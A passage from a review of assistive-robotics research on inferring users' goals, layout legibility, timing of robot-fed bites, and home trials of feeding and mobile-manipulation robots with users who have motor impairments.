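Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate β, the rationality index, instead of fixing it in advance. They call this estimate the robot's situational confidence. If a person's actions look almost random under every goal on the robot's list of possible goals, the list is probably incomplete.

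Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, applied this to steering an arm. For each goal, the robot calculates the excess cost of the person's path, which is how much worse it is than the best path to that goal. Leaving out a term for the robot's prior assumptions, the estimate is

β = tk / (2 × excess cost),

where t is the number of time steps and k the number of directions in which the arm can move. The person's share of control is 1/β, or all of it if β is below 1.

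Suppose that after ten steps in three directions, the diner's path towards the water has an excess cost of 30 as a path to the melon and 36 as a path to the bread. A robot that assumes a β of 1 calculates that melon is about e⁶, or 400, times as likely as bread, so its belief in melon is above 0.99, even though the path is a very poor way to reach the melon. The estimated β is only 15/30 = 0.5 for melon and 15/36 = 0.42 for bread, so a robot using situational confidence leaves her in full control. If she wanted melon and her excess cost for melon were 3, the estimated β would be 5 and the robot would take 80% of the control.

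Zurek and colleagues tested situational confidence with 11 people, who used a keyboard to steer a simulated seven-joint arm. When the person's goal was on the robot's list, the method worked about as well as policy blending and better than no help. When the goal was missing, blending pulled people towards a wrong goal, and in one task it kept them from pouring out a cup. Situational confidence avoided this, but it gave almost no help until the robot had learned the new goal, and participants rated it low at that stage.

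After participants had demonstrated each missing task five times, the robot added it to the list, and people then needed fewer key presses than without help. Five demonstrations could be a lot to ask of a diner who uses the robot because steering is tiring.

Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also mistake poor control for a new goal. A diner whose hand slips may take such an indirect path to the melon that β falls below 1. The robot would then stop helping someone who especially needs help. Estimating β separately for each user might help, but the robot would first have to observe each user pursuing known goals.

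The opposite mistake happens when a goal the robot can't represent resembles one it can. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide an arm so that a cup of coffee stayed away from their bodies, a goal the robot could not represent. Some of the paths also kept the cup away from a laptop, which the robot could represent as a goal, so it inferred with high confidence that people were trying to protect the laptop. Similarly, if a diner is reaching for a water glass behind the melon, the path will closely match a reach for the melon until the fork has passed it. More varied evidence can expose such mistakes, but it may come too late for the current bite.

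Situational confidence was still useful when people pushed the arm to correct how it carried a cup. In another experiment by Bobu and colleagues, 12 people corrected either something the robot could represent or something it couldn't. When it couldn't represent the correction, a robot that estimated its confidence learned fewer wrong lessons than one that learned from every push, and participants noticed the difference. Otherwise, the two methods did about equally well.

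### Proposing new goals during the task

 Fu and colleagues use a particle filter whose list of goals changes during the task as a language model proposes new ones. The model makes many proposals in parallel, and the robot groups those that mean the same thing. It stops when the estimated coverage,

1 − (goals proposed only once) / (all proposals),

reaches 0.95. If 20 proposals include a single goal that came up only once, for example, coverage is 0.95 and the robot stops. This measures how fully the robot has sampled the language model's ideas, not whether they include what the person wants. An unusual wish could still be missing.

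The robot therefore also checks the person's steering. If her command points more than 90 degrees away from the robot's movement for every candidate goal, the robot stops helping and asks the language model for new candidates. This test is lenient, since a diner steering towards a glass 60 degrees to the side of the melon would still count as possibly wanting the melon. The damage is limited because the robot helps only when its belief in a goal is above 0.8, and even then its command gets 10% of the weight.

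Twelve people from a university campus compared this method with direct control and two recent alternatives. CASPER uses a vision-language model to infer the user's goal and takes full control once the user confirms it. SAPS mixes the person's commands with those of a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into movement. SAPS had an advantage because participants told it their goal aloud.

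When the robots had prior training or ready-made skills for a task, Fu and colleagues' method succeeded more often than both alternatives and took less time. On new tasks, SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time, while the particle filter reached 100% by the third attempt. On the first attempt, though, users had to steer through the whole task because the robot had no skill for it yet. Overall, the method was about as fast and successful as direct control, but users spent less time steering. Eleven of the twelve users preferred it.

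Participants said that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal" and that SAPS "often resisted their inputs". The complaint about SAPS shows that even a robot that has been told the goal, such as "open the cabinet", can move in a way the person doesn't want and then has to work against.

### Who took part

None of these papers reports a participant with a motor impairment. Javdani and colleagues recruited only able-bodied people for their feeding study, most of the other studies used students or people with technical backgrounds, and Belsare and colleagues leave tests with motor-impaired users to future work. Both the benefits and the drawbacks may therefore be different for people with motor impairments. Someone who tires quickly might accept slower movement in return for less steering, but might also find it harder to overrule a robot that has shown her a wrong guess about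 her goal.

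## Laboratory experiments on workspace layout and on the moment of action

In the shared-control experiments, the objects stayed in place and the robot had to interpret the person's actions. Researchers can also rearrange the table before the person reaches for an object, or change when the robot acts. A better layout helps the robot infer which object the person wants. Timing still matters once the robot knows this, because a diner who wants melon may not want it yet.

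### Scoring a layout

Goal recognition design judges a layout by its worst case, the most steps a person can take before the goal is clear. Tung, Luebbers and colleagues (2024), in *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration*, instead score how well a robot could guess the goal at each stage of a task. They use a standard formula for legibility, in which the probability of a goal G is proportional to

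exp(−[C(S→Q) + C\*(Q→G) − C\*(S→G)]).

Here C(S→Q) is the cost of the person's path from the start S to the current position Q, and C\* is the lowest possible cost of a path between two points. The expression in square brackets is the detour, which is the extra cost of the whole trip compared with going straight to G. Each unit of detour divides a goal's weight by e, or about 2.7.

In the earlier kitchen example, the fridge and the sink are both four steps away. If the person first steps left, she has made no detour on the way to the fridge, but a trip to the sink would now take six steps instead of four. The probability that she is going to the fridge is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88. If she steps straight ahead, she has made no detour towards either one, and the probability stays at 0.5.

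When the most probable goal is the right one, the layout scores the difference between the two highest probabilities, which is 0.76 for the step to the left and 0 for the step ahead. When the most probable goal is wrong, the layout loses a fixed penalty multiplied by the length of the path so far. Tung and colleagues add up these scores over every goal the person could have at each stage and every order in which the person could do the task. Putting the stool directly in front of the person also improves this total.

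There are too many possible layouts to try them all, so Tung and colleagues use a search algorithm called MAP-Elites. The designer picks features that can vary between layouts, such as the number of barriers and the order of the objects. For each combination of features, the algorithm stores the best layout it has found. It starts with random layouts, then repeatedly takes a stored one, tries small changes such as swapping two objects or adding a barrier, and keeps the improvements. Storing many kinds of layout helps because a mediocre one with five barriers may be only a few changes away from an excellent one.

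### A cooking game and a table of cubes

Twenty online workers played a cooking game in which they carried ingredients across a grid to a pot and delivered three soups. After a practice round, each played in four kitchens. One was a random layout with a middling score, one minimised walking, one maximised legibility, and one combined the last two aims. A program then used part of each path to predict where the player was heading, applying the legibility formula with costs learned from recorded paths.

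Predictions in the most legible kitchen were at least as accurate as in the best of the others at every stage except about 30% of the way along a path. Tung and colleagues attribute this exception to their score, which penalises wrong guesses more heavily the longer the path, so the search gave up some early accuracy to gain more later. That could be a disadvantage for a robot that needs accurate predictions early. *Improving Human Legibility in Collaborative Robot Tasks through Augmented Reality* (Tung, Luebbers and colleagues, 2023), an earlier proposal for the work, used a constant penalty, which would not favour late accuracy.

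In the second experiment, twelve people aged 19 to 31 each worked with a seven-joint robot arm to arrange cubes on a table. When the person reached for a cube, the robot inferred which one and then fetched a different one. Participants wore a headset that made virtual barriers, each 30 cm long, appear to stand on the table. Each participant made eight reaches in each of four layouts. For each cube, the prediction model learned the average hand position at every moment of the reach and how much that position varied.

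| Layout | Spread of hand positions, compared with sorted cubes |
|---|---|
| Cubes sorted by colour and shape | 100% |
| Cubes rearranged, no barriers | 83% |
| Cubes sorted, barriers added | 55% |
| Cubes rearranged and barriers added | 39% |

The spread here is the sum of the variances in the two directions across the table. Barriers reduced it more than rearranging the cubes did. With both changes, the robot needed to see less than half of the reach to predict the cube significantly better than it did with sorted cubes. It also needed fewer training examples, reaching about 90% accuracy with half of the data.

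Low spread alone doesn't make a goal clear. If everyone reached for two cubes along the same path, the spread would be zero, but the robot still couldn't tell which cube they wanted. The legibility score addresses this by favouring layouts in which the paths separate. The experiment also provides little evidence about new users, because Tung and colleagues split the data by reach rather than by person, so the same people could appear in both the training and test data.

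An independent experiment with far more people supports the idea that changing a layout can make goals easier to infer. In *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024), 200 online workers first navigated small grid mazes. A model that assumed shortest routes predicted 71% of their moves, compared with 84% for a neural network trained on other workers' moves. Some of the gap may come from ties, where two moves were equally short and the shortest-route model picked the one the worker didn't take. Another 200 workers then navigated 30 mazes, either in their original form or in one of three redesigns. People with different goals shared fewer moves in the redesigned mazes, and their goals were easier to infer. The redesign based on the neural network worked best, so designers can get better results by using data on how people actually move than by assuming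 they take the shortest route.

### What it costs to steer someone

Virtual barriers leave people free to choose any cube but restrict how they can reach for it. Tung and colleagues don't report how much farther people had to move in the legible layouts. In their 2023 proposal, they planned to ask participants how safe and fluent the collaboration felt and which version they preferred, but the 2024 paper contains no such ratings. It also leaves open whether complex layouts take more mental effort and whether people would keep moving legibly once the barriers were gone.

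These drawbacks could be worse for someone with a motor impairment. A barrier that makes a student reach a few centimetres farther might put a cup out of reach for someone with a weak shoulder. She would also have to remember where not to put her hand. At the restaurant, a headset seems out of the question, but the robot could still slide the bread away from the melon before the diner starts to steer.

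A robot can also steer people by how it moves. Ghose and colleagues tested their method in a game of hide-and-seek where a robot tried to push the hider towards places where the likely strategies call for different moves. In some layouts such places are rare, so the robot has to work harder to get the hider there. *Visual Proactivity* (2026) proposes robot movements that guide a human partner towards a shared goal. In assistance, though, the person sets the goal, so the robot's movements should help the diner show that she wants melon without nudging her towards bread.

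In a follow-up, *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the robot changes only an imagined environment. It shows people two possible paths and asks which they prefer. Suppose the robot carries coffee across a desk where a phone lies on top of a laptop. Every path that avoids one also avoids the other, so no question about this desk can reveal which one the owner is worried about. The robot can instead show her a picture of a desk where they lie apart.

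The method samples several sets of preferences that fit the answers so far and works out the best path for each. It then searches for the object positions and pair of paths whose comparison should most reduce its uncertainty. Tung and colleagues tested the method with 25 people from a university campus, who answered six questions per task with each of three methods. A correlation of 1 would mean the robot had learned the preferences perfectly.

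| How the robot chose its questions | Carrying coffee across a table | Choosing a delivery route |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined environments chosen to be informative | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random paths in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on its current best guess, in one environment | 0.51 | 0.38 |

These are median correlations. The difference between the first two methods in the coffee task was not statistically significant, but participants found the new method's questions easier to answer and less tiring. The researchers had told participants what to prefer, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so the study shows that people can teach an assigned preference this way. Their own preferences may be less definite. The method doesn't require anyone to move around a barrier, but the robot has to interrupt its owner with questions.

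### Why the moment for a bite is ambiguous

Suppose the robot is holding a piece of melon near the diner's face and knows that she wants melon. She is silent and still. She may be ready to eat, listening to her friend, or thinking about how to end a story.

In one experiment in *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025), a researcher secretly controlled a feeding robot according to written rules. When the diner was alone, the researcher generally stopped the arm while the diner chewed, but moved it forward if the diner glanced at it. When the diner had a companion, the researcher moved the arm forward while the companion was talking and stopped it when the companion was about to finish, for example by asking the diner a question. The rules could therefore require opposite actions when the diner was silent, depending on what the companion was doing.

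There is also no single correct moment to act. When participants controlled the arm themselves, they timed their commands inconsistently. The same person might bring the food closer while still chewing one bite, but finish chewing the next before moving the arm.

### Learning from the companions

An early system, SoNNET, predicted whether a person was about to eat, mainly from the behaviour of the other people at the table. Ondras, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Commensality*, recorded 30 groups of three people sharing a meal, with a camera facing each person and a microphone in the middle. SoNNET used six seconds of data on gaze, posture and speech, together with the number of bites so far and the time since the last one. With data on all three people, it scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

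For the robot, Ondras and colleagues removed almost everything about the diner except her bite count and the time since her last bite, partly because people move differently when a robot feeds them. The score fell to 0.66, still above chance, so companions' behaviour provides some information about when a person will eat.

Ondras and colleagues had another reason for leaving out the diner's speech. In early tests that included it, the robot never fed anyone who kept talking. People who feed themselves stop talking to eat, but a diner with a feeding robot has less reason to stop before the food arrives. The researchers concluded that "some level of coercion" was necessary, which they say is also common among caregivers. This decision is as much about the diner's priorities as it is technical, because a robot that ignores her speech may interrupt a story she would rather finish even if her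 food gets cold.

Ten groups of three then tried the robot. One person in each group, who had no mobility limitations but had agreed to keep their upper body still, ate fruit from a robot arm. The robot timed each bite by using SoNNET, by waiting a fixed 44.5 seconds, or by asking the person aloud to look at it and open their mouth. When they had to choose, both the users and their companions preferred SoNNET. But they did not rate SoNNET significantly differently from mouth-opening on how timely, reliable or trustworthy it seemed. Mouth-opening was more distracting and made natural conversation harder, though the robot's voice may partly explain this.

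### Learning from the diner

WAFFLE takes the opposite approach and senses only the diner. It uses a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone worn against the throat, which picks up chewing, swallowing and speech but not other people's voices. Every half second, a small neural network uses the latest second of data to predict the time until the next bite. The robot moves towards the mouth if this prediction, ŷ, is at or below a threshold, τ, and stops otherwise.

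If the prediction is 5.5 seconds, for example, a robot with a threshold of 6 seconds keeps moving, while one with a threshold of 4 waits. If the diner then starts to speak and the prediction rises to 7, both stop. A higher threshold makes the robot more assertive. The system offers users five levels, and the middle one is 6 seconds.

Padmanabha and colleagues trained the network on data from 14 people without motor impairments, who sat strapped into a wheelchair and ate from a commercial feeding robot called Obi. Six moved the arm by holding down a button. For the other eight, a researcher secretly held the button. Everyone ate alone for six minutes and with a companion for twelve.

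The network's predictions for people it had not trained on were off by 2.83 seconds on average, compared with 3.25 seconds for always guessing the average time. With the middle threshold, the resulting stop and go commands agreed 67% of the time with those of the people who had controlled the arm. An arm that always moved would have agreed 40% of the time, so one that never moved would have agreed about 60% of the time. Choosing the best threshold for each person afterwards raised the agreement to 70%.

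Such a modest predictor can still be useful because the robot keeps revising its decision. If it starts moving too early, it can stop half a second later, usually well before the food reaches the diner's mouth. SoNNET, in contrast, committed the arm to the whole movement once it predicted a bite. The smoothie robot described earlier also limits the effect of a wrong guess by waiting before it commits.

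### Eating alone and eating in company

Fifteen people aged 19 to 28, also without motor impairments, compared WAFFLE with a fixed interval of 45 seconds and with mouth-opening. With each method, they ate three bites alone and three while talking to a researcher. For simplicity, Padmanabha and colleagues set the threshold to the middle level for everyone. The table shows how many of the 15 participants chose each answer.

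| | Fixed interval | Mouth-opening | WAFFLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: timing was appropriate | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Alone: "right time" on average | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| In company: timing was appropriate | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| In company: "right time" on average | 8 | 5 | 8 |

When people ate alone, WAFFLE worked well, and 13 of the 15 ranked it first. The end of chewing is a fairly good sign that someone with nothing else to do is ready for more food. The fixed interval was too slow for everyone.

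When people ate in company, 10 participants ranked WAFFLE first, but its lead over the fixed interval was smaller than when they ate alone. People felt more in control with WAFFLE and thought it understood them better, but the two methods did not differ significantly in distraction or in how well they allowed natural conversation. The fixed interval of 45 seconds is a long wait for someone eating alone, but in company it leaves time to talk, and people can plan around it.

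One participant, who spoke slowly and paused to think between ideas, preferred the timer because WAFFLE was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk". Another was happy to talk and eat at the same time, but had to keep unnaturally still before the robot would deliver any food. A third sometimes wanted to wait for their companion to finish speaking, which WAFFLE couldn't detect because it doesn't sense the companion.

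An adjustable threshold would help with some of this. The slow speaker could have chosen a more cautious robot and the talkative eater a bolder one. But the threshold only determines which mistakes the robot makes more often. If its sensors can't distinguish a pause for thought from a pause for food, a cautious robot will bring less unwanted food but will also keep the diner waiting when she is hungry. To tell the pauses apart, the robot needs other evidence, such as the conversation or a signal from the diner.

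The slow speaker suggested combining the methods, so that opening the mouth starts the arm and the wearable sensors can stop it. This would also have made the comparison fairer, because people who started the arm by opening their mouths could not stop it afterwards. Some of WAFFLE's advantage may therefore come from being able to stop the arm rather than from predicting the right moment to start it.

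### Two people with motor impairments

Padmanabha and colleagues then tested WAFFLE in the homes of a 47-year-old man with a spinal cord injury and a 48-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis. They used a different arm, part of a feeding system called FEAST. Each participant ate six bites alone and six in company. Both considered the timing appropriate in each setting, although the woman found it slightly early in company. She said that some caregivers offered her food while she was talking or still chewing, and that WAFFLE did better.

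The man used the most cautious level and the woman the most assertive one. This suggests that people need different settings, but the evidence is weak because he tried only one level, although she tried three. Neither compared WAFFLE with another timing method during the study, though both had used FEAST before with manual controls.

The researchers had also changed how the arm behaved near the mouth. In the previous test, people had opened their mouths to accept the food as it approached, but the sensors had registered this movement as a reason to stop. In the home test, the arm completed its movement once it was within 5 cm of the mouth. This prevents awkward stops, but the diner can no longer use the sensors to stop the arm in the last few centimetres if she changes her mind.

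### Waiting for a request or acting first

WAFFLE starts moving without a request but stops at small signs of reluctance. Outside feeding, experiments comparing robots that wait to be asked with robots that don't have had mixed results. In a table-preparation task by Baraglia and colleagues (2017), people worked best with a robot that helped whenever it could, yet most preferred to decide when it should help.

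Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, found more support for robots acting before they are asked. Eighteen adults built seven-layer towers of toy bricks from memory. Each layer needed four bricks of one colour, and the fourth lay on the far side of the table. Participants built one tower alone, one with a small mobile robot that fetched bricks on request, and one with a robot that fetched the fourth brick without being asked. Both kinds of help slowed the task, because people waited for the robot, but made it less tiring. Twelve participants liked the proactive robot best, five preferred to ask, and one preferred to work alone.

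The robot had little to guess about the tower, since a layer's first brick usually showed which colour the fourth had to be. The robot also rarely misunderstood what was happening, because an operator controlled it from a nearby desk. Participants thought the operator was only monitoring the session. As in the sliding-block experiment with a timer, people welcomed unrequested help when there was hardly any doubt about what they needed.

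In *When May I Help You?*, Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026) put 28 pairs of people in an escape room with a talking humanoid robot. In half the sessions, the robot gave scheduled hints but otherwise spoke only when someone said its name. In the others, it responded to everything anyone said and offered help after 90 seconds without interaction. The proactive version had about 98 interactions per session, compared with 29 for the other, but the two received similar ratings.

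Thirteen of the 14 pairs with the reactive robot solved the room, compared with 10 of 14 with the proactive one. Vitry and colleagues report this as a trend, with a p-value of 0.077. That value matches a test that counts the 56 participants separately, even though the members of a pair succeed or fail together. Counting pairs gives a p-value of about 0.33, so the difference could easily be chance. Still, the result gives no reason to think that answering everything helps. A robot that answers everything treats remarks between two people as if they were meant for it. At the restaurant, "you have to try this" might be an offer to a friend, and a robot that waited to hear its name would not act on the remark.

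### Which food, which moment, or no more food

In the layout experiments, the robot had a list of possible objects, and the person always acted first. In the feeding experiments, the food was chosen beforehand, so the robot only had to decide when to act. In a real meal, the choice of food and the timing can affect each other. A diner who turns away from a piece of bread may want to finish her sentence, in which case the robot can solve the problem by waiting, or she may have wanted melon, in which case waiting won't help.

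The layout also affects what a person's timing means. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses the timing of a person's corrections to a robot as evidence of their goal. It draws on 3,585 corrections by 120 people, who watched an arm carry shapes towards coloured holes and pushed it when it went wrong. If the arm's paths to the melon and the bread are the same at first, an early push from the diner probably concerns something else, such as the arm's speed. If she pushes just as the paths separate, she is more likely to be rejecting the food the robot has chosen. Moving the two items apart would let her reject that food sooner.

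A robot can't learn that a diner has had enough from a clearer table layout or better-timed bites. WAFFLE predicts the time until the next bite, which only makes sense if there will be one. Someone who has finished chewing and sits quietly because she is full may look just like someone ready for more. Padmanabha and colleagues made this difference harder to learn by excluding from the training data two people who weren't hungry and took very few bites.

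## Trials in homes and interviews with users and caregivers

Laboratory studies of feeding robots usually keep the food, table and lighting much the same for everyone. Amal Nanavati, who develops such robots, told the University of Washington that researchers need this control to test one component in isolation, but it leaves out the variety of real meals. Home trials include that variety, but with only one or two users, they can show that a misunderstanding happens and how someone recovered from it, not how often it happens.

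*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) reports tests of a feeding arm with six people on a university campus, then for five days in the home of one of them, Jonathan Ko, who has quadriplegia. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding arm that can also hold a drink and wipe the user's mouth. Aimee Whitneck, who has multiple sclerosis, and Benjamin Howe, who has a spinal cord injury, tried it at home. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), a man controlled a mobile robot with electrical signals from his forearm muscles. A second man supplied signals for testing the software but did not use the robot at home.

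| Trial | Users | Length | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanavati and colleagues, campus | 6 | One meal each | Ate a meal of their choice |
| Nanavati and colleagues, home | 1 | 5 days | Ate 10 meals, in bed or in a wheelchair |
| Jenamani and colleagues | 2 | 5 days | Ate 6 meals, after one practice meal each |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 | 12 days | Did 11 tasks, such as drinking from a cup and photographing an aquarium |

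Ko, Whitneck and Howe helped develop the robots they tested and co-authored the papers, so they knew the systems better than a new user would and may have rated them more kindly. Small trials also miss problems easily. If a problem affects one user in five, a trial with two users has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of missing it. Finding a problem in these trials is therefore stronger evidence than not finding one.

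Both feeding robots let the user specify the food, so they don't have to infer from a joystick whether the user wants melon or bread. In Nanavati and colleagues' system, the user taps the food in a camera image and chooses among three outlines that the software draws around it. FEAST follows an order the user gives at the start of the meal, shows its next choice and goes ahead if the user doesn't change it within 10 seconds. Asking the user resolves most of the ambiguity about food, and most misunderstandings in these homes were about other things.

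### Signals with a second meaning

By default, FEAST holds the food in front of the user and waits for an open mouth before moving closer, but people also open their mouths to talk. For a meal in company, Howe replaced this signal with a gesture of his own, holding his mouth open for longer. To create a gesture, the user names and describes it and records a few examples with and without it. A language model then writes a short program to detect it. Whitneck kept the standard detector after finding that it reacted only to a very wide opening, so ordinary speech didn't set it off. Padmanabha and colleagues' WAFFLE doesn't wait for an open mouth, and its timing suited both people in its home phase.

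FEAST used a nod after a sip as the signal that the user had finished. Whitneck leans forward to drink, which lowers the head, so the robot wrongly detected a nod and moved the drink away too soon. Whitneck switched to a button, which has no other use during a meal. A button suits users who can move an arm well enough to press it.

Some of the people who ate on campus controlled the robot by voice or with a mouth joystick, and couldn't use either while chewing or talking. If such a user gives no command, they may want nothing or may be unable to ask. Being unable to use the controls at these times was the main reason some people needed much longer per bite than others. The median time per bite ranged from one minute to almost two and a half, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

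Even finding the user's mouth could be difficult. The camera could pick out the face of a caregiver standing behind the user, so Jenamani and colleagues made their robot stop if a face appears outside the expected area. In Ko's home, reflections on his forehead made the software detect faces that weren't there, until he asked a caregiver to put a cap on his head. In some light no adjustment helped, and Ko steered the fork himself because he didn't want the robot "nearing my eyes" on its own.

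Yang and colleagues' robot had trouble identifying ordinary household objects. The user named an object aloud, and the robot helped him line up the arm with it. When he wanted to put a lid on a cup, the robot mistook the cup for the lid because the cup had two colours. The lid was outside the camera's narrow view at first. This resembles the earlier problem of a goal missing from the robot's list, but here the goal was missing only until the robot turned. Partly because of the robot's mistake, the trial took 1.25 minutes longer than the same task under manual control. The user learned to bring objects into view and to ask for the "cup with lid" instead of the "cup", and the "energy drink" instead of the "can".

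His muscle signals were also ambiguous. He wore a sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm, and software inferred which hand movement he was attempting, even though his injury prevented him from making most of it. With five gestures on the right hand, the software was correct only 77% of the time, so Yang and colleagues reduced the number to three. They also programmed the robot to discard doubtful readings and act only when at least 6 of 11 consecutive readings agreed. In tests, this smoothing cut false commands from about 4% to 0.1% on the left and from about 8% to 0.5% on the right, but it added a delay of up to 0.44 seconds. A robot that reads a joystick many times a second could use a similar rule to avoid acting on a single slip of the hand.

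The researchers typically had to retrain the software twice a day, usually because a sleeve had shifted or its contact with the skin had changed. This gives some support to Newman's claim that robots need continual personalization. But these changes affected how the electrical signals related to the man's intentions, and the trial provides no evidence that his preferences changed.

### Misread instructions and deliberate workarounds

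FEAST lets users change its behaviour in ordinary language. A language model translates each request into new settings, the software checks that they are within safe limits, and the robot reports what it has changed. The only steps the model can add are a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a withdrawal of the arm.

When Whitneck asked to use the button after taking a sip, the model applied the change to the fork and the wiper as well. The robot's report revealed the mistake. Whitneck asked how each action ended, tried several more requests, and then succeeded by giving a separate instruction for each tool. Belsare and colleagues found a similar benefit in the laboratory from showing people which object the robot had inferred. At home, though, the robot's explanations came from the same kind of model that had made the error, so they could be wrong too.

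Users also gave commands that didn't match their goals. Sometimes, after a failed attempt to feed someone, FEAST didn't detect that the food was still on the fork and went back to the plate for more. Users then told it to spear an empty part of the plate so that it would return with the piece it already had. A robot that learned from the literal command would infer that they wanted an empty fork.

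Steering the fork to Ko's mouth normally took many small movements. He changed the arm's resting position so that one button press, which turned a single joint, would bring the fork to him. Ko and the FEAST users had learned how the robot responded and used that knowledge to work around its weaknesses. They were neither acting as if alone nor teaching the robot their goals. Skilled users may therefore be especially hard for a robot to learn from, unless it can identify which of their commands are workarounds.

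Such workarounds need controls that let the user step in. During the six campus meals, users resolved 47 problems through the app, while researchers intervened 24 times. One person accounted for 22 of the 47, largely because of on-screen pop-ups. During FEAST's six meals, researchers intervened 18 times, mostly for hardware and network faults, and answered 20 questions from the two users.

### How much the robot should do

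Later researchers have drawn a rule of thumb from "Is more autonomy always better?", a 2020 paper on robot-assisted feeding by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, that a robot is good enough for practical use if it picks up 80% of bites. Ko's experience suggests that the threshold depends on what the user can do about the bites it misses. The robot picked up at least 80% of bites by itself in only five of his ten meals. In the other five, he combined its automatic movements with his own steering, sometimes letting it position the fork before taking over. He still found it "weirdly empowering" to feed himself, even if it took three times as long.

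Yang and colleagues' user tried both manual and assisted control. To fetch an energy drink from the kitchen, he had to drive the robot out of his bedroom and through a narrow hallway. With assistance, the robot followed a planned route as long as he signalled forward, but his command took priority if he turned against the route or signalled backward. The task took 738 seconds under manual control and an average of 517 seconds with navigation and alignment help, or 30% less.

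That figure comes from one manual trial and two assisted ones. Practice may explain part of it if the manual trial came first, since his manual times for drinking from a cup fell by about 33 seconds a day. For tasks close by, manual control was sometimes as fast as assisted control because he could see the gripper on the cameras and correct it. Assistance still made the cup task more predictable, with times varying less than half as much. So assistance was most useful when the robot was far away or out of sight. The user's choice of object still determined the goal.

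Before building FEAST, Jenamani and colleagues spoke by video with 21 people who need help to eat, and no single default could satisfy all their wishes. One wanted the robot to choose bites during social meals so that nobody would have to specify everything. Another said that pressing a switch and then waiting took away the feeling of control. One wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until just before it reached them, while another had to eat slowly because of a tube in the windpipe.

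People may also want different amounts of automation for different parts of the same job. Ko was happy to adjust the robot's positions, but of the map it used to avoid obstacles he said, "Totally automate that." Similarly, participants in Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment wanted help with difficult movements but wanted to choose the food themselves.

### Eating with other people

The 21 people interviewed for FEAST made 46 types of request. The finished system could handle 36 of them, and Nanavati and colleagues' system could handle 17. Jenamani and colleagues made both counts, which don't measure how much each type of request matters. Even a short trial revealed preferences that the settings couldn't represent. Whitneck wanted plenty of ranch dressing on potato wedges and less on chicken, but FEAST had a single dipping-depth setting for all foods, so Whitneck had to keep changing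 it between bites.

Where a companion sat changed what people wanted from the arm. Whitneck's companion sat on the right, directly across from the robot, so Whitneck asked it to withdraw after every bite. Howe's companion sat in front of him, where the arm was hardly in the way, and he sometimes forgot that it was there. Seating positions could have helped a robot predict this difference, which a general rule for "social meals" would have missed.

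Timing also had to fit the conversation. FEAST can repeat the last action automatically after a countdown, which Whitneck set to 100 seconds for the social meal. This was still too short, and Whitneck kept watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation. Whitneck planned to choose a much longer countdown next time. Like the players in the sliding-block experiment, Whitneck had set the timing in advance, but without knowing how long a wait would suit the conversation.

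To gather ideas about restaurants, Kashyap and colleagues had each of their six participants describe a meal out while an image generator drew the scenes. It drew them first as a six-panel story and then as nine key moments, such as waiting for food. Sessions lasted about 75 to 90 minutes. The researchers analysed what participants said but not the pictures, because the generator could add things nobody had asked for.

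The participants expected what the robot had to do to depend on the setting. In a noisy room, it would have to separate its user's voice from everyone else's. At a buffet, it would need to move around, and one participant wanted it to carry plates while she used her cane. Several wanted it to take part in shared customs under their control. For example, it might lift a glass when its user wanted to join a toast, but it shouldn't propose one. Some wanted it to stay out of conversations with their companions, while others imagined it introducing itself or joining in.

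Participants thought a discreet robot should be quiet but should also warn them before it moved, for instance with a small traffic light. The FEAST home trial supports both preferences. In company, Whitneck and Howe turned off the robot's voice and relied on its screen. But when Howe was waiting for the robot to wipe his mouth, the wiper blocked his view of the screen, so with the voice off he couldn't check what he was supposed to do. He suggested adding a small display to the gripper.

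Participants in Kashyap and colleagues' sessions didn't use a robot, so the findings are better evidence of what people hope for than of what they would tolerate. Some of their wishes may conflict in practice. Participants wanted the robot to anticipate needs, such as preparing to pay as the meal ends, but they also wanted to stay in control. One expected it to notice tiredness from a shaky hand, as his friends do, while another didn't want it to know about people's disabilities. Kashyap and colleagues recommend that robots respond to visible symptoms without inferring a diagnosis. But a robot needs to know how often a diner's hand slips in order to interpret her commands, and that information reveals something about her disability.

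### Preferences in people's own words

People can also tell a robot how to behave before it starts to help. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) compared three ways of collecting these preferences from ten adults with paralysis. Participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen. The preferences covered how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how far away it should stay.

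| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose settings for seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Ordinary language | Said or typed what they thought of each phase | 6 min 16 s |
| Pairwise comparison | Chose between two versions of the robot, up to 153 times | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 choices |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken almost two hours. Participants found this method much more tiring than describing their reactions in ordinary language, but it is a weak baseline, since Tung and colleagues' laboratory system asked only six well-chosen questions per task. The questionnaire is a fairer baseline, and it was two minutes faster than ordinary language. Ordinary language scored better than the questionnaire on mental and physical demand but slightly worse on effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the worse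 scores to one participant who was exhausted from doing the comparisons just before.

People answering in ordinary language can mention things a questionnaire leaves out, but the system then has to interpret their answers, which ranged from 4 to 226 words. For example, "That scared me, it's too fast" seems to call for a lower speed, though more distance or an earlier warning might also have prevented the scare.

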